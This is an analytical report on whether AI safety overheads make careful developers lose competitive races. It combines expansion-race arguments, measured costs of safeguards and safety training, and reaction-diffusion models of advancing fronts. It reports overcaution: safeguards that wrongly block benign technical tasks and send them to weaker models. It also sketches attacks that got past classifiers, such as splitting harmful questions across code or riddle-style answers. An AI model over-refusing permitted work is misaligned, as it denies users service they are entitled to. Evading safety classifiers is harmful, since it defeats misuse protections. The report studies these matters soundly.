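# Do small safety overheads lose expansion races? What models of advancing fronts say about AI competition

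## The worry and the terms needed to test it

A safety overhead is the fraction of speed, growth, capability or resources that a competitor gives up to be safe or to respect its values. People who work on AI also call it an alignment tax. The competitor might be a company that tests its models before releasing them, a state that limits its military use of AI, or a civilisation spreading from star to star. In each case, the fear is that a rival with no such overhead grows a little faster, the difference compounds, and the careful competitor ends up with almost nothing.

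Biologists have a well-developed theory of a similar contest. When two strains of bacteria spread across a dish and one is slightly faster, researchers can calculate how much of the dish the slower strain should end up occupying, then test the prediction by growing the colonies. It is harder to determine whether their results also apply to AI developers or to space.

### The argument at full strength

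The economist Hanson (1998) gave an early, careful version of this worry in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagined colonists who send out "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that no one has reached. Colonists differ in what they value, each colony is free to act on its own values, and the process runs for a very long time. Under those assumptions, the colonists at the edge descend from whoever kept up the fastest average pace. Any group that stops to do something else falls behind, until those in front "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

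Jim Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) turned this into a general claim. Some values suit a race to colonise space better than others, so, all else equal, those values will be over-represented among the most powerful civilisations or AI systems. Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more than selection between civilisations, unless someone fixes a civilisation's values early on. In a discussion under the essay, he contrasts "pure grabbers", who want expansion more or less for its own sake, with "safe grabbers", who want it only if it is done safely. If the two groups race separately, he expects the pure grabbers to win, for the same reasons that he expects AI labs focused on capabilities to beat labs focused on safety. If the safe grabbers instead join the other side's project to make it safer, they slow it down, and the project gradually sheds those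 who push hard for safety.

The comparison with AI labs can't count as evidence because it assumes that the less careful lab wins, which is the question at issue. Buhler calls the selection thesis trivially true but says he is very unsure how much the effect matters. One commenter thought selection was extremely weak between civilisations and fairly weak within them, arguing that strong selection needs many diverse agents competing for a long time.

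In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a rival that values only growth. When it arrives in a new galaxy, it burns everything there to reach the next one about 1% faster. A civilisation that wanted the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would hate to do this, and two such civilisations could both gain by agreeing to stop. The power-seeking rival has no reason to agree, because it loses nothing it cares about by burning galaxies. Carlsmith chose the 1% for illustration and claims no expertise in the physics of space settlement, but the figure is a good test of the worry because people would dismiss a 1% difference in most other settings.

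The argument assumes only that competitors differ in their values, that some values slow them down, that faster competitors get more, and that nobody can end the race. It doesn't require a malicious rival. Persuading most competitors to be careful doesn't help much, because a single exception is enough for the argument to hold.

Claims about present-day AI companies are more hedged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first, and that countries may face the same trade-off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that competitive pressure could favour the least morally conscientious actors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives the worry as a reason for dropping the company's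 promise to meet certain standards even if its competitors do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this has not happened yet. This argument serves the interests of a company that wants to keep releasing models, which is some reason to check it by other means.

### Two kinds of overhead

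Carlsmith separates two burdens that people often lump together as alignment tax. One is the effort of making an AI pursue a chosen goal, whatever that goal is. If this is hard, anyone who cares what the system pursues has to spend time and computing power on it. Good goals may be harder to instill than others because they are harder to measure. For example, a company can measure clicks more easily than how well people's lives are going.

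The other overhead comes from the content of the goal. Suppose engineers solve the first problem completely, so that an AI does exactly what its owner wants. It may still be at a disadvantage if the owner wants it never to lie, to protect frail human bodies, to think hard before doing anything irreversible, or to refuse to burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed.

The two kinds of overhead affect a race differently. A rival who wants paperclips also has to get its AI to make paperclips, so it carries much of the first kind too, and only the difference between the two parties' overheads counts as a handicap. Research can also reduce the first kind, but better engineering does nothing about a rule against lying. The careful party may, however, be able to put off some overhead of the second kind until the race is over. This hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption that agents with good values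 can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources.

Real safeguards can mix the two. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that the company runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to biological weapons. In some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model for users. Refusing to help with such weapons is part of the content of the company's values. But the company needs a separate classifier because users can trick the model into misbehaving, which is a failure of pointing. A developer that could train a model to refuse reliably would presumably save most of the 5%.

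### What "losing" can mean

The mildest outcome is a smaller but stable market share. If two companies split a market evenly and one takes on a safety overhead, its share might fall to 45% and stay there. Because the loss has a definite size, the company can decide whether safety is worth it.

By contrast, if the careful party's share tends to zero, it eventually falls below any fraction, however small. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use this result in a model without geography, where AI lineages compete for resources. A type with a higher long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers a slower one by any given factor, even if the slower type grows the whole time.

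A competitor that grows even slightly slower than its rival will eventually have a share close to zero, but a small difference can take an enormous amount of growth to matter. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose two competitors start at equal size and an overhead cuts one's growth rate by 1%. Each time the faster one doubles, the slower one grows by a factor of 2^0.99. The faster one must double a hundred times to become twice the size of the slower one, and by then it has grown by a factor of about 10^30. If the overhead is 10%, this takes ten doublings, or roughly thousandfold growth, and only that amount of growth looks possible in an ordinary economy.

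Extinction means the number of survivors reaches zero. Slower growth alone doesn't cause it, since a population growing at 99% of its rival's rate is still growing. The rival must also seize what the careful party holds, harm it, or push it below some minimum viable size. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) gives an example of such a minimum in a model of AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. If the agents collaborate, so that their chance of success rises with their number, there is a critical population size. The population declines below that size because losses outpace additions, and grows rapidly above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. A careful competitor with a threshold like that could die out after losing only part of its numbers.

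Careful behaviour can survive competition and still fail to protect people. In Lo and Zhao's model, an aligned AI provides a service to humans that reduces its own replication. If humans reward all AIs alike, selection favours no alignment. If they direct their help accurately enough towards aligned AIs, selection can favour partial or even full alignment. Yet the amount of alignment that selection favours may be too little to stop the human population from declining.

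### Fronts and mixing bowls

A front is the moving boundary between fully occupied and unoccupied territory, like the rim of a patch of mould spreading over a slice of bread.

The growth rate, r, is how fast a population or an economy multiplies when resources are plentiful. Yeast that doubles every two hours in fresh dough has a growth rate of about 0.35 per hour. The dispersal rate, D, is how fast members of a population spread through space. Dandelion seeds on shifting winds are a reasonable example, because they drift in no preferred direction. Mathematicians model such movement as diffusion, in which going twice as far typically takes four times as long.

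Well-mixed competition has no spatial structure, so every competitor meets every other. Two strains of yeast compete this way in a sourdough starter that a baker stirs every day. Neither strain can reach the flour first by being nearer to it, so the outcome depends on growth rather than dispersal.

*Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* (2012) defines a competitor's advantage in two ways. In a well-mixed population, it is the ratio of the two growth rates, minus one. At an expanding frontier, it is the ratio of the two front speeds, minus one, and this is the speed advantage, s. A competitor that slows its front by 1% gives its rival a speed advantage of 1.01%, so for small overheads the percentage of speed lost nearly equals the rival's advantage. The difference is larger for large overheads. If a competitor gives up half its speed, its rival's advantage is 100%.

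One strain's advantage over another can differ between the bowl and the bread, because front speed depends on dispersal as well as growth. Chance also acts differently at a front. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek, 2008) analyses a simple model in which mutants, even those that reproduce less well, can "surf" on the advancing edge and become unusually common for a while. A harmful mutation is in effect an overhead, so a handicapped type can sometimes get further at a front than a well-mixed model would predict.

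### From overhead to possession

A safety overhead leads to a lost position in four steps. First, the overhead has to slow growth or movement. A 5% addition to the cost of running a model comes out of the company's margins, and its effect on growth depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the money. Second, slower growth or movement has to slow the front, though not necessarily by the same percentage. Third, the slower front has to end up with less territory, which depends on head starts, the shape of the space and how soon the empty ground runs out. Fourth, whoever arrives first has to be able to stay. Hanson assumed that the first seed to land at an oasis gets it, ignored differences in the resources needed to defend one, and acknowledged that he had given little attention to slower waves of colonists that follow. Any of these steps can shrink or enlarge the loss, so the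 size of the overhead alone doesn't determine the final loss.

Applying invasion models to AI is an analogy, and each of its assumptions needs checking separately. Hanson suggested in passing that his analysis might extend to companies colonising "spaces of possible concepts and designs". It might, but it is unclear whether such a space has a frontier or what would make two designs neighbours. An AI company can launch a product in a hundred countries on the same day, so its expansion looks more like the sourdough than the mould.

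Crawley and Tanaka set a decent example of borrowing from ecology. They write out each assumption, such as that agents disappear at a constant rate however many there are, and that computing power and stolen credentials never run short. They note which parts of the model would have to change if one failed, and they call the result a toy theory not meant for precise prediction.

Simple models of spreading microbes assume that cells move only to nearby ground, that they move in random directions, and that daughter cells inherit their parent's growth rate. AI developers, by contrast, choose where to expand. They also copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so a safety practice can spread to a rival or disappear from the company that invented it. A government can also impose the same overhead on all developers at once.

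They can also change course mid-race, which a slow-growing bacterium cannot. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified race leaned more towards the unsafe option, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies. But if developers behave at all like that, the overhead in a realistic model can't be a fixed number, because a competitor that starts to lose ground may drop its safety measures.

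## How large safety overheads are in current AI systems

Published safety overheads from 2025 and 2026 range from under 1% of the cost of running a model to about half of its score on reasoning tests. In products that large developers sell, the typical overhead is a few percent. Overheads can take the form of higher computing costs, wrongly refused requests, lost capability or delayed release. Developers can reduce one of these by accepting more of another, so a low figure for one may accompany a high figure for another.

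### Computing cost and refusals

The most detailed figures are for classifiers, the detection programs that Amodei said make up close to 5% of running costs for some Anthropic models. The company's researchers have published two generations of these classifiers. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. Together they increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. On 5,000 conversations from the Claude.ai chat service, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

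A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past this design by scattering a harmful question across harmless-looking computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that made no sense to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. The researchers' first fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, which screened all traffic and passed on about 10%. In the production version, a linear probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The probe adds almost no compute because it is a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer.

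| Version | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attack attempts | Share of live queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the older classifiers, not by the guarded model. If the older classifiers used 23.7% as much computing as the guarded model, as in the 2025 paper, the production version uses about 0.8% as much. This is this report's own estimate, and it is rough because the classifiers in the two papers guarded different models. The refusal rate of one query in 2,000 includes correct refusals, so the rate of wrong refusals is at most that. All of these figures are for a system that guards only against chemical, biological, radiological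 and nuclear weapons.

Checks that run after the model has answered can also need little extra computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation after it responds. The model has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A false alarm need not affect the user, because the answer has already arrived.

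### Sending requests to a weaker model

Fable 5's other safeguards are much more intrusive. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for most of biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the switch made those sessions 20% less useful (a hypothetical figure), the average loss across all sessions would be under 1%.

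But some users lose much more than others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers versions up to Fable 5.2, tells cybersecurity users to expect high fallback rates and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. A drug company might lose most of the benefit of the better model, while a novelist might never notice the safeguards.

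The closest thing to a controlled measurement comes from two configurations of one model that Anthropic released in September 2026. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult technical tasks for AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo points out that none of the tasks are about cybersecurity. The safeguards reacted to subjects such as graphics-chip code and formal proofs.

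The gap is about 8% of the score, but the estimate is imprecise. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 2.8 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to ten points. Scoring rules can also affect the measured gap. paddo notes that on two other benchmarks in the same release, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened, which overstates the loss to a user who would have received a weaker model's answer.

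*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, though virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. We can't tell from these percentages how many wrong blocks remain, but they suggest that much of the overhead at launch came from haste.

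### Training for safety and removing data

The largest measured overheads come from academic work on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained two versions of one such model, s1.1-32B, each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One version was trained on the DirectRefusal dataset, where each response is a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal, and the other on SafeChain, where each response includes long reasoning before the refusal. They then tested each version on three sets of mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 new harmful prompts.

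| Version | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model scoring lower than it had before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7.1 points, or 11%. The loss varied a lot between models. On the science test, SafeChain lowered the score of a model derived from DeepSeek's R1 by only one point, while another model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written anyway. SafeChain's examples came from a model related to the DeepSeek one.

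These numbers are probably near the top of the range for a competent developer. The researchers call their procedure simplified and note that DeepSeek's own final stage of training worked on reasoning and harmlessness at the same time. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several methods that reduce the loss, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which the best remedy was model merging, which blends the weights of two versions of a model, though a slight loss remained.

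A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from the data for an intermediate stage of training and security tasks from the later reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

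Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The released model's score was therefore about a tenth lower, and its failure rate was twice as high. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the cuts took back only a small part of the new model's gain.

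Moonshot removed the hacking skill on purpose, so the loss handicaps the company only if customers wanted that skill or if the cuts damaged other abilities. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Any wider damage still left it close to the best models on that test, although comparing it with rivals can't show how the uncut version would have scored. The safety benefit may also be small, since Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test.

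### Delay before release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, to a limited group of security organisations. It said it hoped to release models this capable to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Fable 5 followed on 9 June. A two-month delay is meaningful when open models trail the leaders by four to seven months, according to a British estimate in The Decoder. But Fable 5 was also a different model at less than half the price, so safeguards weren't the only thing that changed in those two months.

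Anthropic also shortened the wait for Fable 5 by accepting more wrong refusals. It wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

Weak safeguards can also cause delays. Soon after the launch, a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The interruption lasted at most about three weeks.

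### Why a lower score is not slower growth

A score measures what a model can do at one moment, not how quickly its developer is improving, so a 5% lower score doesn't imply 5% slower progress. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose a developer's capability, however one measures it, grows as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time. If safety removes a fixed fraction c of capability from every model, the developer's capability is (1 − c)e^(gt). It still grows at rate g, but it trails what it would have been without the safety overhead by a constant time of ln(1/(1 − c))/g. With capability doubling every year and c at 5%, that lag is 27 days.

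If safety instead cuts the growth rate, the loss compounds, as in the earlier example of two competitors whose growth rates differ by 1%. With the same yearly doubling, a 5% cut in the growth rate leaves the developer with 71% of the capability it would otherwise have had after ten years, and 18% after fifty. The fear about compounding concerns this kind of loss, which none of the studies above measure.

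Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of capability, because they stop at 100% and a point may be harder to gain at one part of the scale than at another. Converting a difference in scores into time gives a better sense of its size. Fable 5 scored 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1, released twelve weeks later, scored 55.8%. At that pace, the five points that Fable 5.1 lost to its safeguards equal about a month of progress. This rough calculation, also made for this report, probably understates the lag, because some of the improvement may have come from safeguards that interfered less.

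A fixed loss of capability can turn into slower growth if it weakens the tools that a developer uses to build its next model. Fable's classifiers redirect a narrow set of requests about developing frontier language models, but these restrictions apply to customers, and a developer doesn't have to apply them to its own work. For example, Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 and reported speeding up parts of drug design about tenfold. Safeguards can also slow growth if they drive customers away or use up money that the company would have invested.

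Safety overheads also differ in whether they grow with use. Classifier computing and wrong refusals increase as the model is used more, but testing is closer to a fixed cost. People spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the production version of Anthropic's classifiers, and that work is the same whether the model serves a thousand users or a hundred million. Fixed costs are therefore a heavier burden for small developers than for large ones.

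Some safety measures are applied only once but permanently reduce a model's capabilities. The safety training in Huang and colleagues' experiment took ten to fifteen minutes on eight processors, but it weakened the model's reasoning in every later answer. Moonshot removed the data once per model, and every copy of the released model is worse at hacking.

Safety testing can delay a developer's releases by a fixed amount or slow its pace. A developer that releases a model every twelve months might add two months of testing. If work on the next model continues during the tests, the developer stays two months behind its original schedule. If the next model has to wait until the tests finish, each cycle takes fourteen months and the developer's pace falls by a seventh.

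### When safety work helps

Researchers tend to define the safety tax so that it can't be negative. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If performance improves or stays the same, the tax is zero. The 2025 survey goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause.

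At least one paper, SafeChain, found that training on its safety dataset raised reasoning scores on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 examples from the dataset and found that scores fell on all three of their tests. Whether safety training can improve reasoning is therefore unsettled, and the effect may depend on the model.

The case for negative overheads is stronger where safeguards decide whether a company can sell at all. Fable 5's classifiers are an overhead compared with an unguarded release. But Anthropic wasn't willing to release a model this capable to everyone without them, and after the export controls it wasn't allowed to either. Compared with having no product on the market, the new classifier paid for itself quickly. This benefit depends on somebody, whether a government or the company's own leadership, being prepared to block an unsafe release, so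 a rival that nobody can stop gets no such advantage from being careful.

### Systems far more capable than today's

Nobody has measured the safety overhead for systems far more capable than today's, and current trends suggest it could rise or fall. The overhead of guarding against a fixed hazard has dropped quickly, as it did for the weapons classifiers. Some checks may also improve as models do. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude's assessments of its own conversations improve with the model's intelligence, since the same model has the conversation and judges it.

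On the other hand, more capable models bring more hazards to guard against. The weapons classifiers refused one query in 2,000, while Fable 5's safeguards affected up to one session in twenty. The units differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but Anthropic widened its safeguards deliberately. It had long blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons, and it decided this might no longer be enough once its models could do real scientific work. The *System Card* also gives Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability as the reason for a wider safety margin.

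Most of these measurements are also about stopping people from misusing a model. They provide very little evidence about the overhead of making a much more capable system pursue the goals its developer intended. That might take a slightly longer training run, or it might take years of research before the developer could safely use the system at all.

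## How a penalty on growth or movement changes the speed of a front

In the simplest model of an expanding population, a competitor that grows 5% more slowly advances about 2.5% more slowly. In other models the same overhead can slow the front several times as much, or stop it. The result depends on whether the overhead reduces growth, movement or the ability of small groups to survive on their own.

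### The equation and its speed

The simplest model is the Fisher-KPP equation, named after the geneticist Ronald Fisher and the mathematicians Kolmogorov, Petrovskii and Piskunov, who published it in 1937. It describes how the density n of a population changes at position x and time t:

∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² + rn(1 − n/K)

The left-hand side is the rate at which density changes at one place. The first term on the right is the effect of movement. The second derivative is positive where density is below the average of its surroundings, so more individuals arrive than leave, and the dispersal rate D sets how quickly movement evens out the differences. The second term is growth. When resources are plentiful, n individuals add rn new ones per unit of time. The bracket reduces this growth as density approaches K, the most the habitat can support, and growth stops at K.

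The speed of the front comes from its leading edge, where n is tiny compared with K and the bracket is almost exactly 1. Dropping the bracket makes every term proportional to n, a step that mathematicians call linearising:

∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² + rn

If a small population starts at a single point, the solution is a bell curve that widens as the total grows. After time t, growth has multiplied the population by e^(rt). At distance x from the start, the thinning of the bell curve has divided the density by e^(x²/4Dt). The edge of the population is roughly where these two factors cancel, which means that rt = x²/4Dt, or x = 2√(rD) × t. The front therefore advances at a constant speed:

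v = 2√(rD)

This argument sets only an upper limit on the speed, because dropping the bracket exaggerates growth. Birzu, Hallatschek and Korolev (2018), in *Neither pulled nor pushed*, also derive a lower limit. Suppose the density at the edge of a steady front falls with distance x as e^(−kx). Substituting this into the linearised equation gives v = Dk + r/k, which has a minimum of 2√(rD) at k = √(r/D). At any lower speed, the density would oscillate around zero, which is impossible because density can't be negative. The two limits coincide, so the speed is exactly 2√(rD). For yeast with a growth rate of 0.35 per hour and a hypothetical dispersal rate of one square millimetre per hour, the front advances at about 1.2 millimetres per hour.

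A population that multiplies exponentially therefore advances only at a constant speed. A growth handicap that would compound without limit in a well-mixed population reduces the distance a front covers by a fixed percentage.

Girardin and Lam (2018), in *Invasion of open space by two competitors*, studied a model in which one competitor is stronger whenever the two meet. They proved that if both start from a limited area, the faster one spreads into empty ground at the speed it would have on its own, even if it is the weaker competitor.

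Physicists call a front like this pulled, because the sparse population at the edge sets the speed and the dense population behind it follows. In *Front propagation into unstable states*, van Saarloos defines a front as pulled if its long-run speed equals the speed from the linearised equation, and pushed if it is faster. Hallatschek and Nelson, in *Gene surfing in expanding populations*, explain that a front is pulled when individuals can reproduce even in complete isolation, because the few at the very tip then lead the advance.

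The formula for the speed doesn't include K, the density that settled land can support, so halving K doesn't change how fast the front moves. An overhead that applied only in settled territory therefore wouldn't slow a pulled front. One that applied only at the edge would slow it as much as an overhead that applied everywhere.

### What a 5% overhead costs a pulled front

The speed depends on a square root, so a 5% cut in growth alone multiplies the speed by √0.95, or about 0.975. A 5% cut in both growth and dispersal multiplies it by 0.95. These figures and the other worked examples in this section are this report's calculations from the published formulas.

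| Size of the overhead | Speed lost if it reduces growth only | Speed lost if it reduces growth and dispersal equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 20% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 50% |

A rival with no overhead would advance 2.6% faster than a competitor with the 5% cut in growth, and 5.3% faster than one with both cuts.

A 5% cut in dispersal slows the front more if colonists travel less far than if they set out less often. In Birzu and colleagues' simulations, individuals hop between neighbouring patches, and D equals half the share that move in each time step, multiplied by the square of the distance between patches. If a safety rule makes colonists set out 5% less often, D falls by 5% and the front slows by 2.5%. If the rule makes every journey 5% shorter, D falls by almost 10% and the front slows by 5%.

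The growth rate is a net rate, births minus deaths or, for an economy, new capacity minus what wears out. Suppose a population has births of 10% a year and deaths of 8%, so that it grows at 2%. An overhead that cuts births by 5% reduces them to 9.5% and net growth to 1.5%. Net growth falls by a quarter, and the front slows by 13%. Because speed depends on the square root of net growth, a small overhead slows the front by about half the overhead's size only if the overhead is measured against net growth. An overhead that is small relative to gross output can still slow the front substantially if the population barely replaces its losses.

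### Growth that depends on company

Many populations do better when they aren't too sparse, because animals at low density struggle to find mates and some need a group to feed or fend off predators. This is called the Allee effect. A strong Allee effect sets a minimum viable population, while under a weak one a sparse population still grows, but more slowly per individual than it would at higher density.

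A strong enough Allee effect can turn a pulled front into a pushed one, in which growth in the denser region behind the edge drives the advance. Birzu and colleagues multiply the usual growth rate by 1 + Bn/K, where B measures how much individuals benefit from each other's presence. Up to B = 2, the front moves at 2√(rD), the same speed as without cooperation, even though at B = 2 growth per individual peaks 12.5% above its value at the edge. Above B = 2, the speed is √(rDB/2) × (1 + 2/B). The front is 6% faster than a pulled front with the same growth at the edge when B = 4, and 25% faster when B = 8.

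With a strong Allee effect, the formula for a pulled front fails altogether because growth at the edge is negative. Korolev (2015), in *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations*, uses a model in which growth per individual at density n is

r(K − n)(n − c*)/K²

Here c* is the Allee threshold. Below it, the second bracket is negative and the population declines. Between c* and K it grows. In this model r only sets the timescale: the growth rate never reaches r, and it peaks at 0.16r when c* is a fifth of K. The front has an exact speed:

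v = √(Dr/2) × (1 − 2c*/K)

Individuals who move ahead of the front land where the density is below c*, and most die out unless others arrive quickly. The front advances only if growth in the denser region produces enough migrants to make up for those losses. When c* is half of K, the gains and losses balance and the front stands still. When c* is higher, the front retreats and the population eventually dies out, even though it grows well at high density.

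If c* is 0.2 of K, raising it by 5% to 0.21 lowers the bracket from 0.60 to 0.58 and slows the front by 3.3%. If c* starts at 0.4 of K, raising it by 5% to 0.42 lowers the bracket from 0.20 to 0.16 and slows the front by 20%. If c* starts at 0.48 of K, a 5% increase makes the advancing front retreat.

A safety overhead can raise the threshold even if it reduces growth per individual equally at every density, as a fixed running cost would. A population that was just breaking even at c* would then shrink. The full density also falls slightly. The next table sets this reduction at 5% of the population's highest growth rate.

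| Threshold as a share of full density | Speed lost if the threshold rises by 5% | Speed lost to a flat cost of 5% of peak growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.45 | 45% | 21% |

Reducing r by 5% in the same model slows the front by only 2.5% at any threshold, but this is an odd way to represent an overhead, because the reduction slows the losses of sparse groups as well as the growth of dense ones. The flat penalty seems more realistic. It would stop a pulled front only if it cancelled all growth at the edge, but with a threshold at 0.4 of full density, a penalty of about 40% of peak growth is enough to stop the front.

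So a small overhead causes a disproportionately large loss of speed in a population close to stalling, but not in one with a low threshold. Small improvements near stalling also have large effects. A competitor that lowers its threshold from 0.40 to 0.38 of full density speeds up by a fifth, which would offset a fairly large overhead elsewhere.

Pest controllers already exploit this. Korolev gives the example of the European gypsy moth in the United States, which has trouble finding mates when it is rare. Management programmes spread artificial pheromones that disorient the males, which raises the threshold and has effectively eradicated low-density populations. Korolev suggests that raising an invader's threshold might work better than trying to kill it. (The paper's main result is that a high threshold can make natural selection favour individuals who disperse less.)

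### Yeast and simulated fronts

It is hard to measure growth and dispersal accurately enough to test these formulas in the wild, where conditions keep changing. In *Range expansions transition from pulled to pushed waves* (2016), Korolev, Gandhi and colleagues tested them on yeast in the laboratory, where they could vary how much the cells cooperated. When the yeast didn't cooperate, growth at the sparse edge drove the expansion, and the results closely matched the quantitative predictions of pulled-front theory once the researchers had adapted it to their set-up. As cooperation increased, the fronts became pushed.

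*Not all populations expand as Fisher waves* (Gandhi, Yurtsev and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference report on the work, says that the speed of the non-cooperative fronts matched the prediction despite small day-to-day changes in conditions. Chance variation in births and deaths affected the shape of the front much more than its speed. The pushed fronts were faster than the pulled formula predicts, and steeper. There was also some evidence that a front sped up once the density crossed the Allee threshold.

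This is good evidence that growth and dispersal determine front speed as the theory predicts, at least for a simple organism in a controlled environment. The experiment didn't measure how much a 5% handicap would slow a strain, so the percentages in the tables above still rest on the formulas.

Telling a pulled front from a pushed one can be hard even with good data. Birzu and colleagues simulated populations spreading along a row of patches, with random births and deaths, and found two kinds of pushed front. Fronts that move more than 3/(2√2), or about 1.06, times as fast as a pulled front with the same growth at the edge are "fully pushed", and chance events largely average out in a dense population. Fronts that move between 1 and 1.06 times as fast are "semi-pushed". Growth behind the edge drives these too, but rare excursions at the tip still cause large random fluctuations.

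The three kinds of front differ in how much steadier they become as the population gets denser. If density increases a hundredfold, the variance in the front's position falls by a factor of 100 in a fully pushed front, but only by a factor of ten in a semi-pushed front with B = 3. In a pulled front, the variance falls much more slowly still, in inverse proportion to the cube of the logarithm of the density. The same boundary at 1.06 appeared in three different models of cooperative growth, so it doesn't depend on the exact formula for the Allee effect.

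Birzu and colleagues warn ecologists not to conclude that an invasion is pulled just because its speed is close to 2√(rD). A front only a few percent faster may be fully pushed, and most field measurements aren't precise enough to detect the difference. Estimates of how much an overhead slows a front would have the same problem, because two fronts can move at nearly the same speed while one depends only on growth at its edge and the other on growth throughout.

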